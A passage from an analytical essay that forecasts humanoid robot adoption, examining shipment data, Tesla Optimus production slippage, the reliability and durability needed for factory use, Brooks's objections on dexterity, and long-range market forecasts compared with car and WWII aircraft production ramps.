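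Smart Analytics Global describes the same half-year very differently, with over 70 percent of robots in industrial and commercial use, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The difference may come from the word "commercial", which could include robots that shopping malls rent to dance. Such a robot earns money, but that is little evidence that it can pack boxes.

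AgiBot's figures suggest that factory work is a small part of its business. Modern Robotics reports that the company claims to have sold more than 20,000 robots and to have more than 1,000 working in Chinese factories, which is about 5 percent of the total.

Shipments can therefore follow the beginning of an S-curve without showing that demand will last. Audiences pay to see a dancing robot partly because it is unusual, so each additional one makes the rest less valuable. In the Bass model, by contrast, each buyer makes the next more likely through imitation. Training centers need robots to develop better ones, and they will keep buying only while someone funds that development. Modern Robotics, citing Caixin, reports that investment in the Chinese industry fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October.

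Suppose shows, laboratories and training centers can use 100,000 robots in total, and each robot lasts three years. Once they have that many, they need only about 33,000 replacements a year. If these buyers still took 60 percent of shipments in the third quarter, they were already buying at a rate of about 38,000 a year. Their purchases would eventually have to fall, even if every customer was happy.

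Such slumps are common. In *Riding the Saddle* (2002), Goldenberg, Libai and Muller found that between a third and a half of the consumer electronics products they studied had an early sales peak, then a deep trough, then a recovery to higher sales. They attributed the trough to limited communication between early buyers and the main market. A forecaster would have been badly wrong to treat the first peak as the ceiling or to extrapolate from the first climb.

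Unit counts also count a $4,900 research robot the same as a full-size factory machine. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree's total revenue rose by 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026. World humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in the first half. The comparison is loose because Unitree also sells robot dogs, but revenue is growing more slowly than shipments. Repeat orders and paid working hours would be better evidence of demand than revenue or unit counts, but few makers publish them.

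### The Optimus record

| When Musk said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Low production in 2025, and "hopefully" high production in 2026 | About 1,000 built in 2025; early production in late 2026 |
| January 2025 | Roughly 10,000 built in 2025 | About 1,000 |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 built in 2025 | About 1,000 |
| April 2026 | Production at Fremont starts in late July or August | Started by October 21 |
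| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

According to Fast Company Middle East, the 2025 robots had overheating joints, weak wrists and short battery life, and worked at less than half the speed of the people they were meant to replace. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, as Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports.

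Tesla then ended production of its Model S and Model X cars to free a line in Fremont. On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk declined to give a target for the year. He said the rate was "literally impossible to predict" because Optimus has 10,000 unique parts and the line would "move as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part".

That was a better forecast than his earlier ones. In the missing-parts example from the section on factories, increasing the number of parts from 2,000 to 10,000 delays the ramp by only about nine weeks if suppliers fix shortages at the same pace. But one part that nobody knows how to make durable can delay it indefinitely, and for Optimus that part seems to be the hand.

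Tesla wrote in July that the first robots from Fremont would go to its "Optimus Academy" to collect training data. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) says the company was building several hundred a week by late September. It also cites a report that the hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the AI couldn't handle unfamiliar tasks. At 300 a week, Tesla would need less than three weeks to build the 800 robots that put Galbot fifth in the world that quarter. Tesla still isn't in the top five, presumably because its robots weren't going to customers.

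*Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tesla described Fremont as an "Early Ramp" in its October update and set no output target. Musk said on the earnings call that customer shipments could begin in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pushed deliveries to late 2027 because of problems with hands, durability and AI. In December, Musk said Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

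This is an ambitious but not absurd factory schedule. Model 3 output grew 25-fold in the year after its second quarter of production. If Optimus output also grew 25-fold, from 400 a week, Tesla would be building 10,000 a week in the fall of 2027, about half of the million-a-year capacity.

Musk's record suggests a later date. Over about two and a half years, he moved his hoped-for date for high production from 2026 to the end of 2027, a slip of at least 0.4 years per year. If the date keeps slipping at that rate, the remaining year becomes about 20 months and large-scale production begins in the second half of 2028, though the robots would still need useful work to do.

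### How reliable must a humanoid be?

Suppose a robot succeeds at 99 percent of its tasks and attempts 500 in an eight-hour shift. It fails about five times, or once every hour and a half. If a worker takes five minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs 25 minutes of help per shift.

| Success per task | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift with no failures | Help needed per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
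| 90% | 50 | almost none | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 15 seconds |

At 90 percent, one worker can look after at most two robots, so the robots save little labor. At 99 percent, one worker can look after about 19, if they don't fail at the same time. 99 percent may well be good enough for moving boxes in a warehouse.

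Failures matter much more on a car assembly line. If each failure stops a line that builds 60 cars an hour for five minutes, five failures a shift mean 25 fewer cars. A line with 20 such robots would spend more time stopped than running. Its managers would probably want a success rate of at least 99.99 percent, which means a hundred times fewer failures, even though the job looks the same.

A robot's success rate also depends on how the task is defined. If unloading a dishwasher takes 40 separate grasps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only 67 percent of the time. A robot that notices a dropped fork and picks it up again does much better, so the ability to recover can help more than a steadier grip. Time between human interventions is therefore usually a more useful measure than the success rate of single movements.

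Hands also have to last. A hand that closes twice per task, for 500 tasks a shift and two shifts a day, closes 600,000 times in a 300-day year. If it wears out after 100,000 closings, the owner replaces it six times a year. At a hypothetical price of $5,000, replacements would cost $30,000 a year for each hand, more than many humanoids cost.

Safety near people sets a separate threshold. Factories usually fence off a conventional industrial robot, and its emergency stop cuts the power. A walking robot falls over if it loses power, and a full-size one is heavy enough to hurt somebody. Standards bodies have been writing rules for robots that must actively balance. Until a robot meets such rules, its owner may have to keep people out of its way, which would exclude it from most homes and many workplaces.

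### Results from real workplaces

The most detailed public results come from Figure, which ran its second-generation robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for much of 2025. The robot loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. Figure reported that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The company's goal was to place over 99 percent of parts correctly, with no interventions during a shift. At 72 parts an hour, a 99 percent success rate would still mean about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. The forearm failed more often than any other hardware.

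Agility said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had been working commercially since mid-2024. That comes to fewer than 300 per working day. Both results are company figures, each for one simple, repeated task, and neither company published a full record of failures.

The founder of UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, says humanoids in factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, including services, or about 640,000 yuan each. A robot that works at half speed for 16 hours does one person's eight-hour shift. If employing that person costs 100,000 yuan a year, the robot takes more than six years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

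American factories in the early 1980s expected a robot to pay for itself within three years. To meet that standard, this robot would have to become more than twice as efficient or its price would have to fall by more than half. That is plausible, since UBTech's revenue per full-size robot was already about 16 percent lower than in 2025. But an early buyer whose robot falls short of the standard is paying to experiment and may not order a second batch.

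### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts for self-driving cars appear earlier, co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. People rely on touch to handle objects, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, but videos of people working don't record what those sensors detect. Developers trained AI to process speech and images using decades of recordings, but nobody has collected comparable touch data.

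He also thinks full-size walking humanoids are too dangerous to stand near, because they use powerful motors to stay upright and release a lot of energy if they fall. He recommends staying at least three meters away. He expects that in 15 years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but they will have wheels and won't look much like people.

Robot makers are responding to the point about touch by adding sensors to fingertips, and Figure says those on its third-generation robot can detect a force of three grams. The training centers that buy so many humanoids exist partly to record what happens when a robot handles real objects. Robot arms have also become skilled without anything like a human sense of touch. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed arms making espresso drinks for 13 hours, after they had learned from practice and human corrections.

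These replies weaken the claim that dexterity is out of reach, but they don't show that robots will have it soon. A coffee machine is always in the same place, and according to the latest reports, Optimus's problems are its hands and unfamiliar tasks, much as Brooks would have predicted.

The industry is partly proving Brooks right about wheels. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be the fastest-growing type, at about 120 percent a year. Forecasters will count them as humanoids, so the shipment forecasts could come true even if Brooks is right about legs.

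### What the long-range forecasts assume

The next table shows forecasts of annual shipments. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are investment banks. Their clients use such forecasts to decide which shares to buy, and investment banks earn fees when robot makers go public. The other forecasters are market research firms. Morgan Stanley's figures come from Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026), and Omdia's figure for 2035 comes from the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the forecasts.

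| Forecaster | From | To | Growth per year | Reaches about a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 18,000 in 2025 | 510,000 in 2030 | 95% | 2031 |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | 50,000 in 2026 | 446,000 in 2030 | 73% | 2032 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | 70% | 2032 |
| Omdia | 13,000 in 2025 | 2.6 million in 2035 | 70% | 2034 |
| Goldman Sachs (2024) | 250,000 in 2030 | 1.4 million in 2035 | 41% | 2034 |

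The forecasts agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because forecasters read each other's work and the same company announcements. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia has said shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

None of these forecasts includes a ceiling. Morgan Stanley published something close to one in 2025, a projection of a billion humanoids in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s and rapid growth afterwards. If robots last ten years, keeping a billion in use takes 100 million new ones a year, slightly more than the number of vehicles carmakers build worldwide. RBC Capital Markets, another investment bank, projects a $9 trillion market by 2050, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). That figure is the "addressable" market, meaning what makers could sell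 if everyone who might use a robot bought one.

So far the short-range forecasts have been too low. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It doubled the forecast to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June. Forecasters in the early 1980s predicted too many industrial robots for a similar reason, as both groups relied heavily on recent growth.

Forecasts of how the robots would be used have fared worse. In January 2026 Counterpoint predicted that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed in total by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and automotive work would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. The total is on course to pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. But manufacturing and logistics accounted for only 18 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, and by August Counterpoint expected service and industrial uses to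 take five years to become the main source of demand.

We can repeat the calculation for those working robots alone. If factories and warehouses take about 8,000 humanoids in 2026, growth of 95 percent a year would bring that to a million in 2034. At 73 percent a year it would take until 2035, and at 41 percent until 2041. Any wait for better hands would push these dates back, unless the growth rate already allows for it.

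### If every robot found a buyer

A few analysts have asked how fast production could grow if robots could do most physical work and demand were practically unlimited. They include Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Both pieces compare robot production with car and wartime production.

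The car industry builds about 90 million vehicles a year. If a car weighs 1,500 kilograms and a robot 60, the same weight of material would make more than 2 billion robots. That estimate is too high, because robots contain far more motors and electronics per kilogram. Smart Analytics Global's forecasts for 2026 imply an average price of about $27,000 a robot. If the average car sells for $30,000, the industry's annual revenue would buy about 100 million robots, roughly a twentieth of the estimate by weight.

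Even so, converting car plants would take years. These plants don't make robot hands or the compact gears and screws that move robot joints, and Tesla's suppliers are already struggling to keep up at several hundred robots a week. Modern Robotics reports that China will also require export licenses for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software from December 29, 2026. This could slow makers elsewhere.

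Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once AI can do all mental work and robots can replace human manual labor, the number of robots and robot factories could double about every year with current physical technology. Humanoid shipments are growing faster than that now, but they are starting from a tiny base, and manufacturers get parts, power and buildings from the rest of the economy. If shipments doubled every year from 54,000 in 2026, they would pass a million in 2031 and 100 million in 2037.

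American aircraft manufacturing in the Second World War shows how production ramps up when demand is assured. The forecast in the table comes from a logistic curve fitted to only the first three years of production.

| Year | Military aircraft built | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | |
| 1941 | 19,400 | |
| 1942 | 47,800 | |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 78,300 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 94,300 |

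The forecasts are 9 and 2 percent too low, which is far more accurate than the same method's forecasts for Waymo, solar panels or the Model 3. This could be luck, but it may also be because the government had promised to buy the aircraft and the designs already worked, so factories were the main limit. Humanoid makers don't yet have guaranteed buyers or proven designs. The curve also could not have predicted that production would fall by about half in 1945, when the war ended and the government canceled its orders.
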